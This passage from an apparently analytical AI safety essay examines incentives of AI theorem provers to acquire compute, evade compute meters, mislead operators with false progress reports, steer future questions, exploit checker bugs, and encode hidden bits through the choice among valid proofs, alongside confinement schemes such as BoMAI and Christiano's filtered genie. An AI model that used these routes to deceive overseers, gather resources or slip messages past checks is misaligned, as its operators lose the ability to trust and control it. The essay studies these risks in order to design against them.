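Deterrence of this kind changes what the system does but does not remove its incentive to control compute. If taking the other machines carries a shutdown risk of one half, the system does best to leave them alone and accept a 0.39 chance of success. Under the definition from Everitt and colleagues, the incentive exists if that chance would change if compute alone took the value it would have had under the other plan. With 90 units and no added shutdown risk, the chance would be 0.59, so the incentive remains, though the risk outweighs it. If the network's monitoring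 later breaks down, the same system with the same objective will do better by taking the machines.

The formula is an assumption, and real proof searches are unlikely to follow it exactly. Some problems need one particular idea, and fifty more units of the same search would barely improve the chance of finding it. Others become easy above a threshold, such as when a long calculation fits into memory, and for these a small addition could be worth a large risk. The AI has some incentive to acquire compute as long as more compute improves its chance of success, but the strength of that incentive depends on how the chance changes with each addition.

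### When no more compute is worth having

The amount of compute a system has reason to acquire depends on whether further calculation could still improve its result and on the resources that calculation would use. A system that benefits from compute therefore doesn't necessarily have reason to acquire an unlimited amount.

Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, uses a rule for game-playing programs that he had developed with Eric Wefald. The program keeps performing whichever computation has the highest expected benefit minus cost, and it makes its move once no computation has a positive net value. The expected benefit of looking further into a rival to the move that currently seems best is

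∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, taken over all x above α,

where α is the value of the current best move and p(x) describes how likely the rival is to have the value x after the computation. Outcomes below α contribute nothing, because the program would stick with its current move. A computation that cannot change the choice is therefore worthless, even if it costs nothing. The same reasoning explains the figure of 0.40 for settling P versus NP: only if P=NP, which has a probability of 0.04, would the system switch bets, and it would then gain 10.

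Russell tested an algorithm of this kind at the board game Othello, against a standard program that searches to a fixed depth. When the standard program looked six moves ahead, Russell's won six games out of eight while examining about 76,000 positions, roughly a sixtieth of the standard program's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to establish which program was the stronger player, but a program that weighs the value of its own calculations may use far less compute than one that doesn't.

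The clearest point at which to stop working on a mathematical question is when the checker accepts a proof. Further search can't change what the system should return, so under the success objective it no longer has an incentive to get more compute for that question. It only needs to deliver the proof before the deadline. There may still be doubt about whether the formal statement matches the question somebody asked, but a system whose objective refers only to the formal statement has no incentive to resolve that doubt.

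Many answers come without a proof. Suppose the system has calculated a number and is 99% sure it is right. It can check the calculation by another method, which would find and correct nine out of ten remaining errors. The first check reduces the chance of error from 1% to 0.1%, the second to 0.01%. Each further check helps less than the one before but still helps, so if checking uses nothing the system values, it never has a reason to stop before the deadline. More compute would let it run more checks in that time. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes a similar problem, in which an AI with the job of removing the dust from a single room might use up a large share of the world's resources checking its work again and again.

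A price on computing changes this. If each check costs 0.001 in utility, the first one is worth making, because it adds 0.009 to the probability of being right. The second adds only 0.0009, so the system should stop after one. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, prove a general result of this kind. They consider a system that chooses between options of uncertain value and pays a fixed cost c for each computation. If it acts optimally, the expected number of computations is at most

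(1/c) × (expected value with perfect information − expected value of the best option now).

For the choice between Hobson's bets, the difference in the brackets is 0.40 when the probability of P=NP is 0.04. If 0.001 is deducted for each computation, the system would therefore perform at most 400 computations on average, even if more were available.

This limits the average but not the worst case. In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, a safe option succeeds half the time and an uncertain one succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with both rates equally likely. If simulations of the uncertain option use little enough compute, it is best to continue until successes outnumber failures by two, or the reverse, at which point the odds between the two rates are four to one. When the score is level, the next two simulations leave it level with probability 4/9. (Hay and colleagues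 give 1/3, but the two possible orders each have probability 2/9, and the correction doesn't affect their point.) The score can stay close for any length of time, so no fixed number of simulations is certain to be enough. But the chance of still being level after twenty simulations is only about 3 in 10,000, and the system eventually stops with probability one.

The proof of this bound requires c to be greater than zero, and the bound grows without limit as c shrinks. The success objective has no c. It depends only on whether a correct answer appears, regardless of how much compute was used, so the system has a reason to save compute only if using it here leaves less for something else that would help it succeed. In an extreme example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an AI whose objective has no penalty for using compute turns the Solar System into computing hardware to evaluate the Riemann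 hypothesis.

The problem is worse for searches that may never end. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) distinguishes between searches that penalize computation, searches with a fixed budget, and exact searches, which may stop only once the result is certain. If a statement is undecidable from the axioms in use, an exact search for a proof or disproof is never allowed to stop.

A system benefits from being able to give up only if something makes giving up worthwhile. Suppose it starts with even odds that a proof exists, and that any existing proof would turn up at the rate in the formula above. After 300 units without success, the probability that a proof exists has fallen to about 5%, and after 500 units it is below 1%. Each further 50 units is less likely to produce a proof, but the chance never reaches zero. With a price on compute, the system abandons the search at some point. Without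 one, it never has a reason to stop, even after decades of failure.

A developer could penalize compute use in the objective, for example by subtracting 0.001 from utility for every unit the system uses. In the original example, where a proof exists, an extra unit raises the chance of success by e^(−c/100)/100, which falls to 0.001 at about 230 units. A system with this objective would stop there, with a 10% chance of failure, even if somebody offered it a free data centre.

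A penalty for using compute removes an incentive to acquire more of it, but may create an incentive to evade measurement. If the penalty depends on a meter, the meter's reading affects the system's utility, so a system that can reset the meter or run part of its search on unmetered machines has a reason to do so.

### What the incentive needs before it affects behaviour

One requirement for acquiring compute is that the AI can take actions that affect what hardware or memory is available to it. A conventional chess engine plays far better than any human, but it searches only over chess moves, so it will never consider closing the web browser to free some memory, however long it runs. A prover that can only propose the next step of a proof has the same limitation. A language model with a command line and an account at a cloud provider could acquire compute directly, and a system that can only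 send text might still obtain it by persuading somebody to provide it.

The system also needs at least a rough model of its own computation. To choose the plan with 90 units over the plan with 50, it must predict that its success depends on a machine and that a larger share of the machine would help. Whether real systems have such a model depends on how people train them.

The system must also look far enough ahead to see the benefit of acquiring compute. Hay and colleagues examine a "myopic" rule, which considers only whether one more computation would be worthwhile on its own. This rule tends to stop too early, because it often takes several computations to change a decision. The same shortsightedness protects against hardware acquisition, because renting a machine helps only if the search that follows succeeds. A system that evaluates each step by its immediate result would see a cost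 and no benefit.

However, training can lead a program to acquire more compute even if it lacks foresight and self-knowledge. For example, a chess program might learn from its own games how widely to explore. When a computer runs out of memory, its operating system may shut down a program to free some, and not necessarily the program that caused the shortage. If exploring very widely at the start of a game happens to shut down another program, the chess program has more memory for the rest of the game and plays better. Training would then reinforce the habit of exploring widely at the start. The chess program would have taken memory from other programs without representing memory or those programs. This example is hypothetical, and a fixed limit on the program's memory would prevent the behaviour. Still, a developer cannot rule out the behaviour just by showing that a program has no concept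 of its own hardware.

The system also needs enough time to benefit from more compute. Suppose a second machine would double the speed of the search, but the search has to stop while the system acquires it. Then the machine is worth getting only if that takes less than half of the remaining time. If an hour remains and a rental takes forty minutes to arrange, the system does better by working with what it has.

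The horizon, meaning the stretch of time or number of questions over which the objective counts results, can matter even more than the deadline. Suppose that a system gets 50 units for each question and can use 40 of them, once, on an improvement that adds 10 units to the current question and every later one. It would have only 20 units left for the current question, and its chance of a proof would drop from 0.39 to 0.18. On every later question, its chance would be 0.45 instead of 0.39. The later gains make up for the initial loss if there are at least four later questions. The system therefore has a reason to make the improvement if its objective counts the total over five or more questions, but not if it counts only the current one.

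The last requirement is that the expense, effort and risk of being caught are low enough to make the compute worth acquiring. These can change quickly. If the developer has already set up a rental account, perhaps for an ordinary reason, renting a machine through it is far easier and less risky for a system than breaking into one.

### Would an AI have reasons not to improve itself?

Arguments about AI often treat acquiring hardware as one form of self-improvement, and assume that any capable system would have an incentive to improve itself. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. (He says that his talk of an AI's fears and reasons can be read as metaphor.)

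Salib applies the standard case for human concern about AI to AIs themselves. A system more capable than humans may have different goals and compete with them for resources, and an AI that builds a more capable successor faces the same risk. In his example, an AI that makes paperclips builds a stronger one to collect steel, and the stronger one starts dismantling the hardware its maker runs on.

Copying its own objective into the successor might not help the first AI. If the objective counts only the paperclips that the system itself makes, the successor will count only its own, and the two become rivals. Sharing a single objective that counts every paperclip would not be enough either, because training can give a system a goal that was only correlated with reward. The first AI may have come to value bending metal into paperclips. If its successor discovers that casting is more efficient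 and comes to value that instead, it will fail by the first AI's goal.

According to Salib, whether an AI would act on these considerations depends on the order in which three abilities appear: recognizing the risk, self-improving, and giving the improved system the right goals. He expects recognizing the risk to be the easiest and getting the goals right to be the hardest. If so, an AI would recognize the danger before it could improve itself, and would hold back until it could get the goals right. He predicts that progress would level off for a while at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

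A system with the success objective has a reason to avoid some kinds of improvement. Retraining could produce a system that no longer aims to prove the theorem, or that proves a different one. The original system would have to weigh this risk, along with the risk of a shutdown, against the gain in ability.

The problem is easier with mathematics than with paperclips, however, because the original system can check a proof without trusting whoever found it. It could build a helper with quite different goals, ask it for a proof, run the result through the kernel, and return it as its own answer. Unless the objective rewards only the first system to return a proof, both systems can also use the same one, whereas paperclip makers must compete for steel. The helper could still take over the hardware or refuse to cooperate, so part of Salib's argument still applies, but the original system does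 not need to solve the whole problem of giving another mind the right goals.

Running the same program on more hardware hardly raises the problem. Salib calls this a "relatively limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement", but he has two reservations. One is that the AI would have to take many complicated actions in the world, perhaps including building a semiconductor factory, and humans might notice and stop it. This is a good point about factories but a weaker one about existing computers, which a system might rent or borrow in minutes. In either case, the calculation with 50 and 90 units already includes the resources needed and the chance of being stopped. These make acquiring compute less valuable, but they don't make it a threat to the system's own goals.

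His other reservation is that great speed might change an AI's priorities. He compares such an AI to a simulated human brain that runs so fast it has trouble dealing with the slow world around it, and ends up very different from the person it came from. This could apply to a system that keeps learning as it runs, but it has little bearing on a prover whose program stays fixed. Forty more units of compute would only let that prover get through more candidate proofs before Friday.

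If Salib is right about successors, his argument may make hardware more attractive. A system that cannot yet rewrite itself without endangering its aim can still run its present program on more machines, which would be the safer way to raise its chance of success. The pause he predicts would then apply to changes in the program, and an AI could keep acquiring compute throughout.

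## Influence over operators and answer checkers

A prover that would do better on a faster computer could get one from the people who run it. They also decide how long it runs, what it has to prove, and what happens to it afterwards. Under the success objective, the system has an incentive to influence any of these decisions that affects its chance of success. It may also be able to influence those decisions, since operators read what it writes.

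### What operators decide

Some of these decisions can help with the question the system is working on. Others matter only if its objective counts later questions too.

| Operator's decision | Value if only the current question counts | Further value if later questions count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running time | More time to find this answer | More time for each later answer |
| Hardware | Helps if it arrives before the deadline | Helps with every later question |
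| Hints | Can shorten this search | An operator who gives hints freely may go on doing so |
| Wording of the question | Helps if the operator can still change it | Later questions may come in an easier form |
| Difficulty of the next question | None | Raises the chance of a later success |
| Whether the system keeps running | Matters until it delivers the answer | Matters until the last question |

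An AI can have an incentive to influence its operators without having an incentive to deceive them. A prover that is stuck may do best by saying so and asking for a hint, which is what its operator would want. But if the operator will extend a deadline only when she hears that the proof is nearly finished, the prover gains by telling her so, whether or not it is true, because the success objective does not reward honest progress reports.

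Persuading the operator to change her question, for example by settling for a special case, helps the AI only if answering the new question satisfies its objective. It does if the objective is to answer whatever she is asking when the deadline arrives, but not if the objective is to answer one particular formal statement.

The value of staying in operation depends on how the objective combines results. A system that maximizes its number of correct answers gains from every further question it might get right, but one that maximizes the percentage it gets right may gain from stopping early. After one correct answer, the second system's score is 100%, and answering another question with a 60% chance of success would lower its expected score to 80%. It therefore has a reason to get itself switched off, or at least to discourage further questions.

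### Steering the next question

Suppose a system answers hard questions correctly with probability 0.6 and easy ones with probability 0.95. If it gets two hard questions, its expected number of correct answers is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. If it can get the operator to ask an easy question second, that number rises to 0.6 + 0.95 = 1.55. It might do this by adding a remark about a promising follow-up or, when a question has several correct answers, by choosing which one to give.

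Steering may take effort away from the first question. Even if this lowers the chance of success there from 0.6 to 0.4, the expected number of successes is 0.4 + 0.95 = 1.35, which is still more than the 1.2 expected without steering. Steering raises the expected total as long as the chance of success on the first question stays above 0.25. But if only the current question counts, steering has no benefit, and in this example it lowers the chance of success by 0.2.

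The attempt might also fail. If it works with probability s, and lowers the expected score on the first question by 0.2 either way, the expected total is 1 + 0.35s, so the attempt is worth making only if s is above about 0.57. If one attempt could make ten later questions easy, it would be worth making even with a 6% chance of working.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on a two-step programming task. The model first wrote test cases for a problem, and earned a reward if they were valid and correct. It then wrote a program, and its reward for the program depended on the tests it had written. Ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which maximizes the total reward over both steps, produced a model that wrote correct but very simple tests. For example, it wrote tests that all had the same output, so that almost no programming was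 needed to pass them. The model earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests.

The researchers also trained the model with their own method, MONA, which trains each step only on that step's reward. This reward can include an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, but not what actually happens later. The resulting model earned less measured reward but did much better on the separate tests.

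The same opportunity exists in mathematics when a system translates a question into Lean and then proves its own translation. A subtly weaker theorem is easier to prove, and Lean's kernel will accept the proof. If training rewards the two steps together, the system has an incentive to make the translation easy to prove. Rewarding the translation only for its faithfulness removes that incentive, though the system may still gain by fooling whoever judges faithfulness.

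### When each question is the whole objective

A common defence of question-answering machines is that each question is the whole of the objective while the system is answering it. The system then has no reason to care what anybody asks next. In reinforcement learning, the usual objective at step i is

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The defence amounts to setting γ to zero. In the example with two questions, steering that is certain to work but costs 0.2 pays only if 0.35γ is more than 0.2, so any γ below about 0.57 would be small enough to prevent it.

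Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of the defence using the causal test from Everitt and colleagues. An agent with the MONA objective has a control incentive on the current state and the current reward, including the overseer's approval, but not on any later state or reward. An agent with the ordinary objective has a control incentive on all of these states and rewards. The proof is short because the diagram for MONA has no arrow leading from later rewards to what the agent maximizes.

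The defence does not remove the incentive to influence operators over the current question. In the earlier search example, going from 20 units of compute to 200 raised the chance of a proof from 0.18 to 0.86. The system therefore has good reason to persuade an operator who could supply the extra compute, even if it will never see another question. A single question can also take a long time. The Riemann proof took about six weeks, which is long enough to ask for a great deal of help.

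A system may also fail to be short-sighted even when its developer gives it a short-sighted objective. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a simple prediction task. The learner predicts two numbers that are each zero on average, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other varies less in the next round. This raises its expected squared error by at least 0.25 now and lowers its error later, much as steering sacrifices part of the first question for the second.

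Learners trained in the ordinary way did not use the opportunity to make later rounds easier. Many began to use it when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners' own objective hadn't changed, but those that happened to make later rounds easier scored better and so were more likely to be copied, which allowed the behavior to spread.

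A developer who rewards each answer separately could still unintentionally favor provers that attract easy questions. This would tend to happen if she kept the version with the most successes each month and a version's answers affected what people asked it. Giving every version the same questions would prevent this. Krueger and colleagues tried a related remedy, rotating learners among copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own earlier influence. It worked in their simple tests but not in a simulation of a content recommendation system.

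### Reward confined to an episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) gives the most detailed argument that a limited horizon removes the incentive to seek power. It describes BoMAI, a theoretical learner that would need far too much computation to build. In each episode, BoMAI exchanges text with an operator who enters rewards, and it always chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward in that episode. The operator stays in a closed room with BoMAI, and the episode ends if he opens the door.

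BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room. By then the episode is over and he has given all its rewards, so nothing that happens outside can increase them. Influence over the outside world or the next episode is therefore useless to BoMAI, however intelligent it is. But influence over the operator while he is in the room could increase its rewards.

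But this shows only that outside influence would in fact be useless. BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise, and it could learn something false. Suppose the reward the operator enters has always matched the number the computer then stores. BoMAI's experience fits two theories equally well: that its reward is what he enters, and that its reward is what the computer stores. Under the second theory, but not the first, BoMAI might get the maximum reward by tricking him into starting a process that alters the stored number after he leaves. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram does not by itself guarantee reassuring behaviour.

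Their solution is to make BoMAI favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory should need less memory if outside events don't affect rewards, because it then has to keep track of only the room and can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends. The paper proves that, with a severe enough penalty on memory, BoMAI will very probably reach a point after which it uses only theories in which outside events make no difference to its current reward.

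The proof assumes that the theories BoMAI considers include the true one, that every sufficiently accurate theory in which outside events affect the reward needs more memory than the true theory, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. The assumption about memory is the least familiar, and the evidence for it is thin. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) examines successful programs for ten simulated control tasks. For tasks with two to four variables, the widest layer of the program's neural network had between 8 and 24 units. For the two tasks with 24 variables, it had 400 and 1,600. This suggests that larger environments take more memory to model, but a direct test would be to add an outside world to one task and see whether the memory needed goes up. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter call the evidence preliminary and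 name a test of this kind as the next step.

The result also holds only in the limit, so it doesn't give a number of episodes after which BoMAI is safe. The authors offer only informal arguments for its safety before then. They expect BoMAI to learn very early that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the world to make elaborate plans.

### Objections to the episodic argument

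*Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), a forum post in which Michael Cohen offered prizes for criticism, drew a long discussion of what BoMAI might do to its operator. Wei Dai, who won several of the prizes, asked whether BoMAI would, if it could, hack the operator's mind to get the maximum reward. Cohen agreed that nothing guaranteed the operator's safety and changed his term for the design from "benign" to "unambitious".

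One reader concluded that BoMAI would never solve any problem harder than manipulating its operator. Cohen expected manipulation to be harder than many useful tasks. If it proved easy, he said, developers could make it harder, for example by having a second person watch the operator and cancel the reward if anything looked suspicious. The reader thought this would make BoMAI more dangerous, since having an easily manipulated operator was what kept it from trying anything worse. Cohen disagreed, arguing that BoMAI is safe because influencing the outside world is useless to it, however easy the operator is to manipulate. He is right if the confinement holds, but if it fails, an operator who is hard to manipulate does give BoMAI more reason to seek influence outside.

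Ending the episode when the operator leaves gives BoMAI an incentive to keep him in the room. Wei Dai imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, BoMAI has an incentive to say no, because a yes would send him out of the room and end its rewards. A prover that earned rewards throughout a session would similarly have an incentive to prolong its proof. Wei Dai suggested letting the operator enter a single reward for the whole episode, and Cohen agreed that this would work.

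Wei Dai also worried that BoMAI might win its rewards by convincing the operator of a persuasive but harmful view of the world, which he would then spread. Cohen replied that BoMAI would have no reason to choose ideas for their effect on the outside world, so such a catastrophe would be a surprising accident. His point about incentives is fair, but BoMAI could still do harm that gains it nothing, just as a recommender can shift its users' opinions as a side effect.

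Another reader asked whether BoMAI in one episode could cooperate with BoMAI in the episodes before and after it, without any communication. Suppose every run of a prover uses the same program. A run might reason that if it steers its operator toward an easy next question, the run before it probably did the same, so its own question is probably easier. It would then steer the operator, even though doing so cannot cause any benefit to itself. Cohen answered that BoMAI considers only what its actions cause, which rules this out. The defence that each question is the whole objective also requires the prover to consider only what its actions cause.

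### Valid answers and accepted answers

"Success" has so far meant a correct answer, but in practice a person or program has to judge correctness, and the AI's objective may be to have its answers judged correct. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to give a convincing solution, which needs to be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. Paul Christiano raised the same problem in the forum discussion, and thought that people who relied on answers that merely looked good would fall behind those with less restricted AI advisers.

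An invalid proof that passes the checker counts as a success for an AI that aims for accepted answers, but not for one that aims for valid answers, so only the first gains by exploiting a flaw in the checker. Suppose a prover can spend its last hour either searching for a proof, with a 0.3 chance of finding one, or looking for a way to make the checker pass a bad proof, with a 0.5 chance of success. A prover that aims for valid answers should search for the proof, while one that aims for accepted answers should attack the checker. If the theorem is false, no valid proof exists, so attacking the checker is the only way to get a proof accepted.

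A short horizon does not remove the incentive to fool the checker, because doing so earns reward on the current question. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method cannot prevent a single undesired action that earns a high reward, and that developers need to combine it with better ways of judging each action.

How far the AI can influence a verdict depends on the checker. Praise, urgency and the prover's reputation have no effect on a small formal checker such as Lean's kernel, which applies the same rules to every line. To get a bad proof accepted, the AI would have to exploit an error in the checker or gain access to the machine that runs it or records the verdict. Real checkers have had errors, but errors are easier to find in a short program, and people can run a second, independently written checker on the same proof.

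When a kernel does fail, however, it can fail completely, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. A system that gets the kernel to accept one proof of a contradiction can use it to prove any statement. A human reader would probably become suspicious if a prover settled every famous conjecture with a half-page proof.

In other respects, human readers are much easier to influence. They get tired, skip steps that look routine, and trust an author who has been right before. A system that aims to have its answers accepted has a reason to exploit these weaknesses, for instance by hiding a doubtful step in a long calculation or stating it with great confidence. It can also persuade a reader to accept a lower standard by arguing that a gap does not matter.

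Cohen and colleagues suggest using the AI's persuasiveness against bad answers. In the next episode, the operators would ask for the best argument that the proposed solution will fail, and hearing it would make them better judges. Wei Dai objected that this argument is also chosen to convince, so the operators would need a counter-argument, then a reply to that, and so on through an exponentially growing tree. This problem is smaller in mathematics, because the operators can require a critic who claims that a proof is wrong to name the faulty step, then ask for that step in enough detail for a kernel to check.

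Rewarding the system for how much its reader learns still gives it a reason to control who that reader is. Cohen and colleagues propose a variant of BoMAI that scores well when the operator makes accurate predictions after reading its output. They point out that without BoMAI's confinement, this system would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better predictor.

When a question is stated formally, developers can have a kernel check the proof instead of relying on a reader's judgement. Cohen and colleagues note that an automated process could give the rewards for simple tasks, and say they include a human to widen the range of tasks, not to make the system safer. With a kernel checking proofs, the prover cannot get a bad one accepted by charming the operator. But the operator still decides how long the prover runs, what hardware it has and what it works on next,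 so a prover with the success objective has other reasons to influence her.

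## The choice among several valid answers

A prover can influence its operator even if it gives her only proofs. A true statement usually has many proofs, and the one it gives her may affect what she asks next.

### How much freedom correctness leaves

Suppose a proof relies on ten lemmas, or smaller results, none of which depends on another. They can appear in any of 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders, and Lean's kernel would accept every one. Choosing an order amounts to making about 22 yes-or-no choices, or 22 bits, which is enough for a system to spell any four-letter word to a reader who knows the code. With a hundred such lemmas, it would have about 525 bits, enough for 111 letters.

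Proofs of the same statement can differ much more than this. *Lean Refactor* (2026) gives two Lean proofs of a competition problem about four whole numbers. One is a few lines long and has Lean try hundreds of possible values. The other factors the equations and takes more than 130 lines of step-by-step arithmetic.

Machine-written proofs can often be shortened a great deal, and each shortened version is another valid proof. The program in *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted* (2026) cut one proof from 151 steps to 10. The language model in *ProofOptimizer* (2025) shortened another AI's solutions to three problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, each by more than half.

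Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared Lean proofs written by OpenAI's models with those in Mathlib. In 40% of OpenAI's proofs, the intermediate claims made the proof larger than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. OpenAI's proofs also achieved 31% of the shortening available from proving each repeated piece once and reusing it, compared with 73% in Mathlib. Part of this gap comes from commands that generate proof steps automatically. Among proofs without such commands, the figures are 55% and 86%. A writer can keep or drop a claim the proof doesn't need, so each such claim is another free choice. Aryal's figures are not evidence that any system has used this freedom for a purpose.

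Readers can react very differently to two correct proofs. Orzel, in *Beauty Is a Trap?*, describes a talk by a mathematician who contributed one of ten research problems for AI systems to attempt. The proof he and his students found made one big jump to a different type of mathematical object, after which the rest seemed inevitable. The AI's proof was a series of valid and reasonable steps with no overall story. He accepted that it was correct but said it repulsed him. Someone who read only the first proof might well go on to ask about that type of object, which probably wouldn't occur to a reader of the second.

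A question with one numerical answer leaves much less freedom. For example, the last digit of 7¹⁰⁰ is 1, which a system could write as "1", "one" or "7 − 6", but a developer can remove that choice by requiring a single decimal digit. The system then decides only whether to answer, and perhaps when.

Some questions fall in between. In the earlier puzzle of finding which of the numbers 4, 5, −3, −5, −6 and 9 add up to zero, four selections are correct:

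- 5 and −5
- −3, −6 and 9
- 4, 5, −3 and −6
- every number except 4

A system that has found all four has two bits of choice.

### When the choice costs nothing

All valid answers are equally correct. In Hobson's version of a proof search, the expression for any string that proves the theorem has the value 1. Under the expression objective, a system that has found two proofs therefore has no reason to prefer either.

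An objective that counts only success on the current question also gives the system no reason to prefer one proof over the other. If the system can deliver either proof before the deadline and the checker will pass both, it is certain to succeed whichever it chooses.

An objective that also counts success on later questions can favor one valid answer over another. Suppose a theorem has a geometric proof and an algebraic one, and the system answers 60% of geometry questions correctly but 95% of algebra questions. The operator tends to ask about what she has just read. If giving her the algebraic proof raises the probability that her next question is about algebra rather than geometry by 0.001, the expected number of successes rises by 0.001 × 0.35, or 0.00035. The system should therefore give her the algebraic proof, since doing so loses nothing on the current question.

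The same objective could favour a long calculation over a half-page argument, because an operator who reads the long calculation may conclude that the system needs a larger machine and give it more compute.

In the earlier example, trying to steer lowered the AI's chance of success on the first question, so it was worth doing only if it was likely enough to work. Choosing between two finished proofs doesn't lower that chance, so any chance of steering successfully is enough to make it worth trying.

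However, the system can choose among proofs without losing utility only once it has the proofs and a prediction of their effects, and getting these takes compute. If each computation reduces utility by 0.001, a gain of 0.00035 does not make up for even one. If using compute does not reduce utility, a system that finds its first proof an hour before the deadline can spend that hour looking for a more advantageous one.

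The system must also be able to predict how the operator will respond to its choice. Probably no system could work out how the order of ten lemmas will change a mathematician's next question. The effect of choosing an algebraic proof over a geometric one is easier to guess, so the worry is more realistic for differences in method than in arrangement.

A second preference can break ties in the same way, even in a system whose objective covers only the current question. Suppose training has produced a system that always puts correct answers first but also slightly favours answers that lead people to use it more. When several answers are correct, even this weak preference determines which one the system gives. A developer who tests only for correctness will not detect the preference, because all the system's answers will be correct.

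In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider a similar case, in which a system judges each prediction by that prediction's accuracy but breaks ties by the effects on later predictions. They think this is unlikely because they can't see how training would select for it. They think the system would more likely give the first acceptable answer it finds, or the one with the highest expected accuracy.

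This reply is fair for a prover that stops at its first proof, since it never has to choose between two. It is less reassuring for a system that writes several proofs and picks one, because that system needs a rule for choosing, and training on correctness alone neither encourages nor discourages a dangerous rule.

### Asking for the canonical answer

A canonical answer is the single answer that a fixed rule selects, such as the shortest proof, with ties broken alphabetically. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a forum post about getting safe answers from an untrustworthy AI, points out that such a rule leaves the AI no freedom, because only one answer is acceptable.

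It is hard to know whether a proof is the shortest. Checking every shorter string would establish this, but there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of up to 1,000 bits. Asking the system for its shortest proof doesn't help if the system might have reasons to offer a longer one.

Paul Christiano proposed a way around this in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). He imagined a hostile but very intelligent "genie" that can communicate only through a filter. The genie gives the filter a proof, and the filter reports only whether the proof is valid. He noted that the genie could still send information through the timing of this one-bit report, so the filter would accept messages for a fixed period, such as ten minutes, and always report at the end.

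A series of such bits can recover a whole proof. The operator first asks whether there is a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until the filter returns a yes. She then asks whether there is a proof of that length that begins with 0. If so, she asks about 00. If not, the proof must begin with 1, and she asks about 10. Each answer fixes one more digit, and she ends with the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs. A proof of 1,000 bits takes about 2,000 questions, half to find the length and half to find the digits.

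The number puzzle shows how this works on a small scale. Write each selection as six digits, one for each of 4, 5, −3, −5, −6 and 9 in that order, with a 1 for every number chosen. The four solutions are then 010100, 001011, 111010 and 011111. They all have the same length, so the operator can start with the digits:

| Question: is there a solution that begins with … | True answer | Digits known so far |
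| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | yes | 0 |
| 00 | yes | 00 |
| 000 | no | 001 |
| 0010 | yes | 0010 |
| 00100 | no | 00101 |
| 001010 | no | 001011 |

After six questions, she has the selection −3, −6 and 9. The system has told her which solution comes first alphabetically, but it could not influence which one that was.

Christiano also described a much faster version, which would need only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion bits long. About 40 of them find the proof's length by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths. The rest use a method from Valiant and Vazirani's *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions* (1986) for reducing a set of solutions to one without knowing what they are.

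The method adds random constraints, each of which about half the candidates satisfy. If there are N solutions, k constraints leave N/2ᵏ on average, so about one remains when k is close to log₂ N. In the puzzle, one constraint might be that the selection contains an even number of the numbers 4, 5 and 9. Two of the four solutions satisfy it, the one made up of 4, 5, −3 and −6 and the one containing every number except 4. A second constraint might be that the selection contains either both or neither of 4 and −3, which leaves only the first of these solutions.

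These constraints happened to work. Two constraints drawn at random leave exactly one of the four solutions about 42% of the time and none about 32% of the time. Valiant and Vazirani used the method for a different purpose, to show that hard search problems remain hard even when they are guaranteed to have at most one solution.

For Christiano's purpose, the operator asks about 40 questions to find how many constraints the system can still satisfy, then lets the whole proof through the filter. This is safe only if the system knows of just one proof that would pass. This procedure gives a randomly selected proof and the slower one gives the alphabetically first, but the system doesn't choose the proof in either case.

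A canonical answer can still be harmful. Christiano acknowledged that the procedure offers no protection if a typical solution to the problem is dangerous. The rule can also increase the harm from a faulty checker. If a bug in the kernel allows a short proof of a contradiction, then every theorem has a short accepted "proof", and a search for the shortest accepted proof is likely to find it. An honest prover working without the rule might never find the bug.

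### Answers of "no" that nobody can check

Christiano's procedure gives the canonical answer only if every "no" is true. The filter can confirm a "yes" because the system has to supply a proof. But the system supplies no evidence when it reports finding nothing, and in general nobody knows of a short certificate proving that no solution exists.

In the puzzle, one false answer is enough to change the result. Suppose the system wants the operator to receive 5 and −5, encoded as 010100. It answers the first question truthfully, then falsely says that no solution begins with 00. The operator concludes that the solution begins with 01. If the system answers every later question truthfully, she arrives at 010100, and every yes has passed the filter. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that unprovable noes let the AI choose some of the bits it communicates.

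Random constraints have the same weakness if the operator draws new ones whenever the system reports failure. A given solution to the puzzle satisfies two random constraints a quarter of the time. The system can report failure until the constraints allow its preferred solution, and the operator will think the first few draws were unlucky.

Christiano's defence was to ensure that a genie loses by falsely answering no. A separate genie answers each question. The operator releases the genie if it supplies a proof and destroys it if it doesn't, and the genie cares more about this outcome than about anything else. In the terms used here, each genie's success objective counts only the current question, so withholding a proof would forfeit its only chance of success.

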